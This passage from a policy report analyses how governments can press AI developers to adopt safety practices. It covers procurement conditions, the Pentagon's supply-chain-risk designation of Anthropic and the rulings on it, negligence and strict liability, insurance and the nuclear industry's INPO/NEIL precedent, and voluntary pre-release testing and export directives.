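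The study was observational, and hospitals choose their inspector. State-inspected hospitals tend to be smaller and more rural, which could hide a real advantage or create a false one. Every hospital in the study was inspected, so the figures cannot show whether inspection saves lives. They suggest that a government can let private bodies inspect on its behalf without obvious harm to patients. This modestly supports using independent verification organisations, the licensed private checkers in several American proposals, for AI. That support is conditional, however, because CMS can check accreditors' work by counting deaths and readmissions and by sending its own inspectors after an accreditor's visit. Catastrophes from AI models are too rare to count, so a government would have to rely almost entirely on follow-up inspections.

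### What governments ask of AI suppliers

American governments already attach conditions to AI purchases, though few concern severe risks. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. That December, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write both principles into their contracts and to ask each supplier for its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. Under the order, a supplier that breaks the terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

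This is a complete contract clause, with termination as the penalty, but it covers something other than safety testing. An agency could add an outside audit or a published safety framework to the same list of documents with little extra procedure. By contrast, on 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that all his department's contracts to buy AI must allow "any lawful use", which prevents developers from adding their own limits.

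States also buy a great deal of AI, but their contracts mostly contain little about it. *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) analysed thousands of contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Boilerplate made up 77% of the provisions, while only 5.3% dealt with transparency, 3.0% with cybersecurity and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. Some contracts run for a decade or more, so a state that adds a safety clause only at renewal could wait years before it applies to a supplier. The paper proposes standard clauses, closer review of riskier purchases, as San José and Colorado already practise, and a fact sheet that suppliers must complete to win or renew a contract.

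California has gone furthest in tying purchases to safeguards. In March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to draw up certifications in which AI suppliers would explain how they guard against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. This is a comply-or-explain approach in which suppliers' contracts are at stake. The certifications do not cover audits or tests for dangerous abilities, although the state could add them. Newsom also told officials to make their own assessment when the federal government labels a company a supply chain risk, in response to its recent labelling of Anthropic.

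### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The Pentagon had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company dropped most but kept these two, arguing that Claude could not yet handle autonomous weapons reliably and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out this history, most of which neither side disputes.

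On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws. The department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

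The department had a serious argument that an army cannot plan around a tool whose maker may object to how soldiers use it. Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. There would have been little to dispute if he had only switched to one of them, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with a handover. The dispute arose from the label and the ban on everyone else.

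Because one of the laws sends all challenges to the federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, which disagreed.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. Section 3252 of Title 10 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin held that this covers secret attacks, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The department's written case was a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. He warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not reach a model once the military had installed it, and that the department tested each version first.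 Government lawyers then argued instead that a future version could be secretly altered, a danger Lin thought many suppliers could pose equally. She noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal.

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That Act's definition of a supply chain risk refers to any person, whereas section 3252 refers to an adversary. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read the Act's verbs as requiring no bad intent. To "deny" a system's operation could mean just declining to allow something, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress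 was concerned with deceptive acts by hostile parties. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.

The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an important operation to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judges usually defer to the military on such predictions. When the same court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in wartime purchasing, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records.

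Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws and orders. The September ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider boycott. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case, arguing that the September ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to the rehearing, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

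The September ruling is awkward for recommended safety practices because Anthropic had not declined any. Its customer punished it for refusing to remove a safeguard, using a purchasing power in some ways stronger than ordinary debarment. The majority's reading could also affect developers whose safety frameworks commit them to restrict or withdraw a model if it turns out to be dangerous, as many do. A Secretary could argue that such a commitment is itself a supply chain risk, because the developer might one day deny the military a model it relies on. A developer that followed the recommendation to publish a strong framework would then be worse placed than one that declined.

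The process was also far from what a fair penalty requires. The official who assessed the risk Anthropic posed was also the one negotiating with it, though the department's regulations assign that assessment to its intelligence chief. Anthropic learned the basis for the designation only after it sued. A contracting officer would avoid most of these faults by publishing an audit requirement in advance and applying it to every bidder.

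### Three constitutional limits

A government that ties contracts to safety practices has to respect free speech and fair procedure, even as a customer. These limits protect developers that decline a practice as much as those that keep a safeguard.

The first is the rule against retaliation. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a Kansas county could not end a rubbish collector's contract merely because he had criticised the county, unless its interests as a customer outweighed his right to speak. A company that sues must show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action, but the government can win by proving it would have done the same anyway. Lin found that the government had not proved this, since Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "rhetoric" and "ideology" in his announcement and the official memorandum cited the company's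 hostility in the press. The Washington court treated the same events as a dispute about what the product would do.

A developer that refuses an audit often explains publicly why it thinks audits are useless. If an agency then rejects the developer's bid, it should be able to point to a written condition that it has also applied to companies that did not criticise audits publicly.

Due process limits how an agency may exclude a company. Losing one contract does not usually give a supplier a constitutional claim, but a damaging official label combined with the loss of the right to compete can. In August 2026 the Washington appeals court applied this rule to Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. Unless there is a real emergency, the government must first give notice, disclose its unclassified evidence and let the company reply in writing. Lin relied on that decision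 in Anthropic's case. A public register of "unsafe" developers barred from contracts would probably need the same steps, which ordinary debarment already includes.

The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions prevents a government from using its money to make people give up rights it could not take away directly. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving funds to fight HIV must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Congress could decide what its money paid for, but it could not use the money to control what the groups said outside the programme. By that reasoning, an agency could require an audit of the model it is buying, but could not require the developer to endorse audits or stop lobbying against them. Whether it could require audits of everything the company makes is less clear,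 and might depend on how similar the design of the government's version is to that of the company's other products.

Federal law can also limit how American states choose their suppliers. Wisconsin barred companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law from state contracts for three years. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the state was not just choosing suppliers but regulating labour relations, which Congress had reserved to federal authorities. If Congress takes over the regulation of frontier AI in the same way, a state that bars developers for declining an audit could lose on similar grounds. A state that asks only for an audit of the software it is buying would have a much better case.

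### How much the government's money is worth

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year. In February 2026, as the dispute reached its height, the company reported revenue running at $14 billion a year. The agreement was at most about 0.7% of that, and revenue kept growing during the spring. Losing a contract also costs a company only the profit on it. If half of the $100 million was profit, losing the agreement for four years would cost at most $200 million. Treating the two currencies as equal, that is no more than the value of the €200 million head start used as an example in the discussion of fines.

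Some government deals bring in almost no revenue. In August 2025, Anthropic agreed to offer Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1. Developers accept such terms because official use reassures other customers and can lead to larger contracts later. Losing the government's approval would therefore harm a developer more than the lost revenue alone, though how much more is hard to say.

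Anthropic told Lin in court filings that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A loss of $3 billion would be thirty times its contract's yearly maximum. Anthropic had an incentive to give the court a large figure, but more than 100 business customers did tell it they were worried about the government's actions, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. These companies feared losing their own government contracts.

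Most of the leverage thus came from frightening third parties, which had the weakest legal basis. Government lawyers conceded to Lin that no statute authorised the order against doing any business with Anthropic. A government can, however, lawfully refuse to buy a model and keep it out of the work it pays others to do. That is a modest penalty for the largest developers, but a small company that sells mainly to the military could not survive it. A purchasing condition therefore works best on the suppliers least likely to train a frontier model. Medicare has much more influence over hospitals because few could replace the quarter of their income that it provides.

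Governments could increase their bargaining power by buying together. States already use cooperative purchasing, in which one state negotiates a contract that others can join, so a single audit clause could cover many government buyers. The Federation of American Scientists warns that this arrangement can also lock many governments into the same bad terms.

Refusing to buy from a developer also works as a penalty only if the government can do without the product. In April 2026, weeks after the ban, Anthropic and the White House were discussing how to work together on Anthropic's new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it, according to news reports cited in Lin's ruling. Only a few companies make models at that level, so an agency that needs one for its cyber defence will find it hard to insist on an audit that the developer has refused, particularly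 if the developer's rivals have refused it too.

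## Liability and insurance: letting courts and insurers price a refusal

A developer can lose money in court even if the government depends on its models. Negligence law lets victims claim damages from a company that failed to take reasonable care, and evidence that the company declined a known safety practice can help them prove that failure. The amount depends on the harm, so legislatures don't have to set a maximum in advance. If the company is insured, its insurer also has a reason to ask about the practice before any harm occurs.

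### The tugs without radios

The best-known American case about a missing precaution arose in March 1928, when two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed a sheltered anchorage, the Delaware Breakwater, in fair weather, and a gale later sank two of the barges off New Jersey. A government station broadcast forecasts twice a day, and that evening's forecast predicted strong winds. Four other tows had already taken shelter at the breakwater, the first because its master had received a forecast and seen his barometer fall. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* received no forecasts because the only radios aboard were the masters' own and did not work.

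Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner of these two had followed most of the trade. The federal appeals judge Learned Hand still found the tugs unseaworthy and held them liable, writing in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that "Courts must in the end say what is required". A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and some in the trade had thought it necessary, so the court could say that they were right and the others too slack. Each tug owed only half the damages for its lost barge because the barges were also in poor condition.

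An AI developer that declines an outside audit could face the same argument. If the six signatories of the White House accord hire auditors by the end of 2026 as planned, a victim's lawyer could point out that the leading companies thought auditors necessary. An official recommendation would also help the victim by showing that the developer knew about the practice, though neither point would decide the case. Hand also wrote that reasonable prudence is usually just common prudence, so a developer is fairly safe in declining a practice that none of its competitors follow. Courts occasionally demand more than a whole profession does. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington State's highest court found eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, although standard practice did not require the test at that age.

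Causation would be harder to prove for a skipped audit than for a missing radio. Hand knew exactly what forecast the crews had missed, and the master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard something like it. If a developer skips an audit, nobody can know what it would have found or whether the developer would have acted on the findings. American courts also often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, so many victims of a cyberattack could get nothing.

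Under a duty to explain refusals, a developer that frankly explained why it declined an audit would give future plaintiffs in these lawsuits proof that it had considered the risk. Its lawyers would therefore prefer a vague explanation, and vague explanations are the main fault of the British code for company boards. A legislature could reduce this problem by telling courts to count a specific, honest explanation in the developer's favour.

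### Pricing a precaution

Hand later turned the idea of reasonable care into algebra. *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. A company is negligent, Hand wrote, if it omits a precaution when

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so P is best read as how much the precaution would reduce that probability.

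Suppose an audit would cost a developer $20 million in fees and delay, and would cut the chance of a $10 billion cyberattack from 0.5% to 0.2%. That reduction is worth $30 million, so declining the audit is negligent. If the audit would cut the chance only to 0.4%, it is worth $10 million and declining is reasonable. The verdict depends on a difference of 0.2 percentage points, which no expert could measure for a new model. A judge or jury would probably fall back on what competitors do and what official bodies recommend, so a recommended practice carries more weight in court than its voluntary status suggests.

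The developer might argue that B should include the head start it would lose to a rival. If that were worth $200 million, declining would look reasonable in both cases. But much of that money would go to the rival, and that part is a loss to the developer, not to society. A court would have good reason to leave it out of B.

Damages, like fines, deter a company only if it expects to pay more on average than it gains by declining. In the first case, an unaudited developer has a 0.5% chance of owing $10 billion, or $50 million on average, if victims always win. An audited developer has taken reasonable care and owes nothing. The $20 million audit is therefore worth buying if victims win more than 40% of the time.

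### Rewarding adoption instead of punishing refusal

A legislature can also reward companies that adopt a practice instead of penalising those that refuse. Congress did this for hospitals, health insurers and their contractors in *Public Law 116–321* (2021). The bill, *H.R. 7898*, requires the Secretary of Health and Human Services to consider whether an organisation has had recognised security practices in place for at least the previous 12 months. If so, the organisation may get a lower fine, an early and favourable end to an audit, or a lighter settlement. It can choose among practices developed by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and several other official programmes. Because of the 12-month rule, it can't qualify by adopting them just after a breach.

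The same law protects organisations that decline the recognised practices. It does not authorise the Secretary to raise fines because an organisation lacks them, or to make audits longer, broader or more frequent. It also does not make anyone liable for choosing not to adopt them. The binding security rule for health data still applies, so a hospital that declines a practice and also breaks the rule pays the ordinary fine. A similar clause in Europe would conflict with the AI Office's plan to send more requests to developers that do not sign its code.

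A discount on fines can have the same financial effect as a surcharge. If the ordinary fine is $1 million and a hospital with good practices pays $600,000, a hospital that declines those practices pays $400,000 more, whichever name the law uses. A regulator could even recreate a surcharge by raising everyone's fine and then giving adopters a discount, and outsiders would have trouble noticing because fines vary from case to case. The HITECH amendment doesn't specify the size of the discount and lets the Secretary grant none. Covington's *HITECH Amendment Provides Some Protection for Covered Entities and Business Associates* (2021) therefore calls it less than a complete safe harbour.

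Ohio offers a bigger reward in its Data Protection Act of 2018. A business sued over a data breach blamed on poor security has a defence if it can prove that it maintained and followed a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The defence covers tort claims, such as negligence, but not claims for breach of contract. When the framework changes, the business generally has a year to comply with the new version. A business that declines every framework has to defend itself under ordinary negligence law, as it would have without the Act.

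Rewards are suited to recommendations that may turn out to be wrong, because a company with a good reason to decline loses only the reward. Rewards have little effect on a company that expects never to face a fine or a lawsuit.

### Certification as a shield for AI developers

Similar proposals for AI would base the defence on a certificate from an outside body. The policy analyst Dean Ball suggested in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that government-authorised private bodies certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. An early version of California's SB 813, also from 2025, would have given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

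In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, the successor to the Great American AI Act draft, would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. Lori Trahan's office collected supporters' statements in *What They're Saying*. In one of them, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification organisations, argues that fixed legal rules cannot keep up with AI. Freedman would rely on competing verifiers that are accountable for real-world outcomes.

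A safe harbour would make that accountability harder to achieve, because lawsuits are one of the main ways harmful outcomes cost anyone money. Suppose a verifier certifies a developer in January. In February the developer's staff discover that the model helps users break into hospital networks, but managers keep selling it. If the certificate gives complete immunity, the hospitals bear their own losses. Verifiers would also compete for developers' business, and an easy certificate would give as much legal protection as a demanding one. Medicare's experience is discouraging, since the Joint Commission often missed serious deficiencies that state inspectors found.

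Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, made a broader objection to tying liability to listed precautions. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so a company can follow every recommended practice and still release a dangerous model. Weil feared that developers would only check off the listed precautions instead of working out what would make their systems safe.

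Weaker protection would answer part of this criticism. The law could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise, so the hospitals could use the staff's February messages as evidence. A developer that hid information from its verifier could lose the presumption, and a verifier that certified carelessly could owe part of the damages.

Weil's own solution was strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its models cause, however careful it was. Declining a recommended practice would then not in itself affect liability. A developer with a good alternative to an audit would cause less harm and pay less, and no official would have to judge the alternative beforehand. The SAFE AI Act, a US discussion draft, would move partway towards strict liability by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

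The usual objection to strict liability is that it discourages innovation. Weil replied that a model worth more to society than it costs should still be profitable after its developer pays for the harm. That is not always true, because developers collect only part of a useful model's benefit, and much of the rest goes to its users. Developers who had to pay for all of the harm would abandon some worthwhile models.

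### Harms larger than a company can pay

Negligence and strict liability both deter less when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. Suppose a developer could pay $30 billion before going bankrupt, and its model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $300 billion disaster. The expected harm is $300 million, but the developer's expected loss is only $30 million. A precaution that halved the risk would prevent $150 million of expected harm and save the developer $15 million. If it cost $50 million, a developer interested only in profit would decline it.

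Insurance narrows this gap but doesn't close it. Trout (2025) estimates in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. With that much cover, the developer and its insurer would together have $50 billion at stake. If the insurer priced the risk accurately, the precaution would save a combined $25 million in premiums and the developer's own losses, which is still only half of what the precaution costs.

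Trout judged in 2025 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could survive a $20 billion bill but that many start-ups could not. Those estimates are already out of date for the strongest start-ups. Anthropic's annualised revenue, about $2 billion in Trout's figures, had reached $14 billion by February 2026. Trout also doubted that inability to pay was the main problem. A race for market share and overconfident founders could make a company careless even if it could cover its liabilities, and companies have less reason to fund safety research when competitors can use the results for free. An outside insurer may correct some of this, because it gains nothing if its customer wins the race.

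But insurance can make companies less careful, since someone else pays for the accident. An insurer can counter this by inspecting its customers, making them pay part of each loss, charging riskier ones more or refusing to cover them. Trout notes that insurers have often failed to do so. Some charged too little to win customers, and others encouraged customers to comply superficially or hide information. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not pay for the research.

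Weil would require developers of hazardous models to buy liability insurance, and would have courts deal with the harms that no insurer can cover. After a small accident that could have become a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages based on the larger risk, so the developer would pay while it still existed. But courts would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, and their estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

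### How nuclear plant owners police one another

Nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent for using insurance to support private safety recommendations. In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated told the industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to obeying the government's. That December the plants' owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every American utility that ran or was building a nuclear plant had joined by the end of 1980, according to David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*

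The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described it in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011). INPO inspected each of 66 sites every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other companies' plants for that inspection alone. The team spent two weeks studying data, two weeks at the plant, and one or two more writing up and reviewing its findings. Inspectors watched operators handle simulated emergencies. They avoided checklists, which INPO thought would encourage box-ticking.

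INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% got a 1, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Every year INPO's president read out all the grades to the 26 chief executives in a private room. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner afterwards, INPO publicly congratulated only the owners of plants with a 1.

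The executives put pressure on one another because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. The trade group NEI (1999) recalled that Bill Lee, president of the utility Duke Power, said they were "held hostage by the performance of the weakest among us". They had to attend a meeting on the evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, who chaired American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his nuclear plant but knew less about two of his coal-fired units.

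Declining INPO's advice could also be expensive. The owners insured their plants with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its customers. NEIL could see INPO's grades and charged less to insure plants with good ones. A plant owner that left INPO would have had to tell NEIL promptly and show how it would get equivalent oversight. No owner had left INPO by the time of the oil spill commission's report, but if one had, NEIL's board would have discussed withdrawing that owner's cover. Without a statute, this rule allowed for an equivalent alternative, specified who would judge it and attached a serious penalty.

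NEIL covered the owners' own losses, such as damaged equipment and lost power. The GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found that INPO sent its reports to NEIL but not to the insurers that covered harm to the public. The public still benefited, because an accident that spread radiation would probably also wreck a plant worth billions. AI developers have no equivalent of the wrecked plant, because a model that helps someone start an epidemic does not damage its developer's computers.

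### The regulator behind the inspectors

INPO had no legal authority, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could fine a plant's owner or shut the plant down. The NRC ran its own inspections. Its inspectors had to read INPO's reports on their plants, but could not keep them or use them as grounds for enforcement. When INPO found serious problems at a plant, it told the NRC.

The history of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania casts doubt on Claims Journal's conclusion that INPO worked without relying on federal authority or costly penalties. From December 1984, INPO reported widespread safety problems there, including workers asleep on the job. It sent letters, held meetings and scheduled extra inspections, but was still dissatisfied with the owner's response when the NRC ordered the plant to close in 1987. A panel convened by INPO then harshly criticised the owner's plan for reopening,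 and several top executives lost their jobs. Peer pressure had failed to fix the plant in more than two years, though it was evidently strong enough to remove executives once the plant was closed.

INPO kept its reports secret, and its officials told the GAO that publication would make plant owners defensive and less candid with inspectors. This is a serious argument against using publicity to penalise refusals. But secrecy also had a drawback for the public. The GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC did not publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The NRC had also cut back one type of special inspection in 1982 because INPO was doing similar work. An AI regulator with a small staff would be even more tempted to let private verifiers replace its own checks.

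### What happened to nuclear safety

Serious nuclear accidents are too rare for statistical analysis, so David and colleagues studied unplanned shutdowns. Most of these begin with a scram, an emergency stop that puts great stress on a reactor and can set off further failures. The researchers used data on 5,349 periods of operation at 47 plants from 1976 to 1991 to estimate each plant's risk of an unplanned shutdown before, during and after the reforms, allowing for factors such as the time since the last refuelling.

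The risk fell substantially, mostly after 1985. The improvement came mostly from plants that had been among the worst before Three Mile Island, while most of the others did not improve significantly. The average operating time between shutdowns of all kinds roughly doubled, from 26 days to 53.

Peer pressure on the weakest plants could explain this pattern, but so could several other factors. The NRC increased its inspections over the same years and kept some unsafe plants closed for long periods. The industry went from 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 to 71 by 1988, and both INPO and the NRC had pushed for better training. Plants with unusually bad records also tend to improve somewhat by chance. Because every owner joined INPO within about a year, there are no non-members to compare with. David and colleagues described the reforms as led by the NRC. The evidence supports combining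 private inspection with public regulation, but it cannot show how much INPO or the insurance discount contributed.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sometimes criticised INPO's inspections as not rigorous enough and questioned whether a body funded by the industry could be impartial. In a presentation, INPO's president, James Ellis, listed numerical grades, confidentiality, industry pressure and insurance rates among the sources of INPO's accountability. The list is plausible but leaves out the NRC's power to close plants.

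### Which of these conditions AI lacks

An insurer needs a way to tell a risky customer from a safe one. Nuclear insurers had few disasters to learn from, but they could study many small failures at plants that stayed in the same place and used a few known designs. A frontier model may be out of date before an insurer has a year of data about it. Developers can also keep their failures private, as California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of doing. Requiring developers to report near misses would help insurers far more than waiting for disasters. Insurers and developers would also have to agree on what counts as an AI incident, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts that they will dispute this.

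AI companies' interests in safety are only partly shared. A disaster caused by one could lead to harsh rules for all, and their signing of the White House accord after the break-ins of 2026 suggests that some recognise this. But American utilities in 1979 mostly had local monopolies, so they could show one another their plants without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, so an inspector on loan from a rival would be a commercial threat. The oil spill commission raised the same concern about drilling companies, which also feared that cooperating on safety could bring antitrust claims. Foreign developers might stay outside any American scheme and still cause an accident that damaged the whole industry's reputation.

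*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) proposes nuclear power as the closest parallel for frontier AI. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident. Each plant carries its own insurance, and if the damage exceeds that, the owners of all the plants contribute. The GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* gives the maximum contribution in 2004 as $95.8 million per plant, payable at no more than $10 million a year. With about 100 reactors, that would have raised nearly $10 billion. The GAO was examining whether owners set up as limited liability companies could pay their share, since their parent companies' assets might be out of reach.

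A pool for frontier AI would have far fewer members. If the six signatories of the accord each promised $5 billion, the pool would hold $30 billion, a tenth of the $300 billion disaster in the earlier example. Victims of a disaster that exceeded the pool would need help from the government, as they would after a very large nuclear accident. But the members would still have a strong reason to ask why one of them had refused an audit.

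### AI insurance in 2026

Insurers have responded to AI mostly by trying to avoid covering it. In January 2026 the data company Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general and product liability policies. The widest excludes injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation arising from generative AI. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the definition of generative AI covers any trained model that can create text, images, audio, video or code, which would include every leading chatbot.

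American International Group, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI claims, S&P Global reports. Berkley has also written an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes. Commercial insurers are no longer just talking about exclusions and have begun to use them, according to *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*. But Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that nobody yet knew how many had adopted them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told the journal that she expected rapid adoption, though some insurers might cover AI for a higher premium. The start-up Testudo plans to sell AI cover.

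Policies that do not mention AI may still cover some AI claims. Trout wrote that this "silent" cover probably extended to most small accidents so far, such as a chatbot giving a customer false information. It is less likely to cover a catastrophe in full, because standard policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for any single claim.

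Insurers have a growing record of AI claims to learn from, but it mostly covers other harms. AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher, cited by Insurance Journal. Patent and copyright claims made up 23% of them, and most of the claims counted as personal injury were about privacy or the misuse of personal data. An insurer can use these cases to price a copyright policy, but can learn almost nothing from them about whether an audit makes a cyberattack less likely.

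Exclusions leave a developer responsible for its own losses, so a company rich enough to pay has no less reason to be careful. But they remove the insurer's interest in how the company behaves. Berkley's absolute exclusion extends to a customer's own AI policies and procedures. Under it, a company with an excellent safety framework would be as uninsured as one that refuses to write one, and neither would get a discount for hiring an auditor.

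Trout doubts that the market will produce anything like NEIL for AI without government help, and proposes requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single mutual insurer that they own together. A captive insurer, which belongs to the company it insures, would not satisfy the requirement. A single insurer would have no competitors, so it could insist on audits without losing customers. But if the law required cover and the established developers owned the only insurer, they could keep out a newcomer by quoting an unaffordable premium. The newcomer would therefore need an independent body to hear its appeal.

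## Withholding approval and ordering a model stopped

A developer that can afford fines, lawsuits and lost contracts still has to release its models to make money from them. A government can use this by requiring official approval before a model goes on sale, or by allowing releases without approval but keeping the power to order a model stopped. Under an approval rule, a developer that refuses a safety test has to wait, and its losses grow each week. A stop order is harder to use against a refusal because the government needs a reason to act, and a developer that refuses testing also keeps officials from learning whether one exists.

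### The voluntary testing window

In early 2026 the US government had no law written for withholding approval from an AI model or ordering one stopped. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says senior officials had considered requiring approval before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. President Trump's executive order of 2 June asked for much less.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) told security agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model still in development would be covered, give the government access to a covered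 model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that would get the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public might wait longer.

A developer that declines all this breaks no rule. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a model. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days of access. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a Washington lobbying firm, says Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The final order's shorter window probably attracts more volunteers, since a company with a lead of a few months can give up one month more easily than three.

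### The directive against Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department took two models off the market without any licensing law. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly check every user's nationality.

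The department did not publish its directive, but Reuters obtained the letter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*). Anthropic said the government was worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and said other companies' models had them too.

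Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that Lutnick most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Officials had sent such letters fairly regularly about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad. Wilfully violating the Act is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, so Anthropic could not realistically have ignored the letter.

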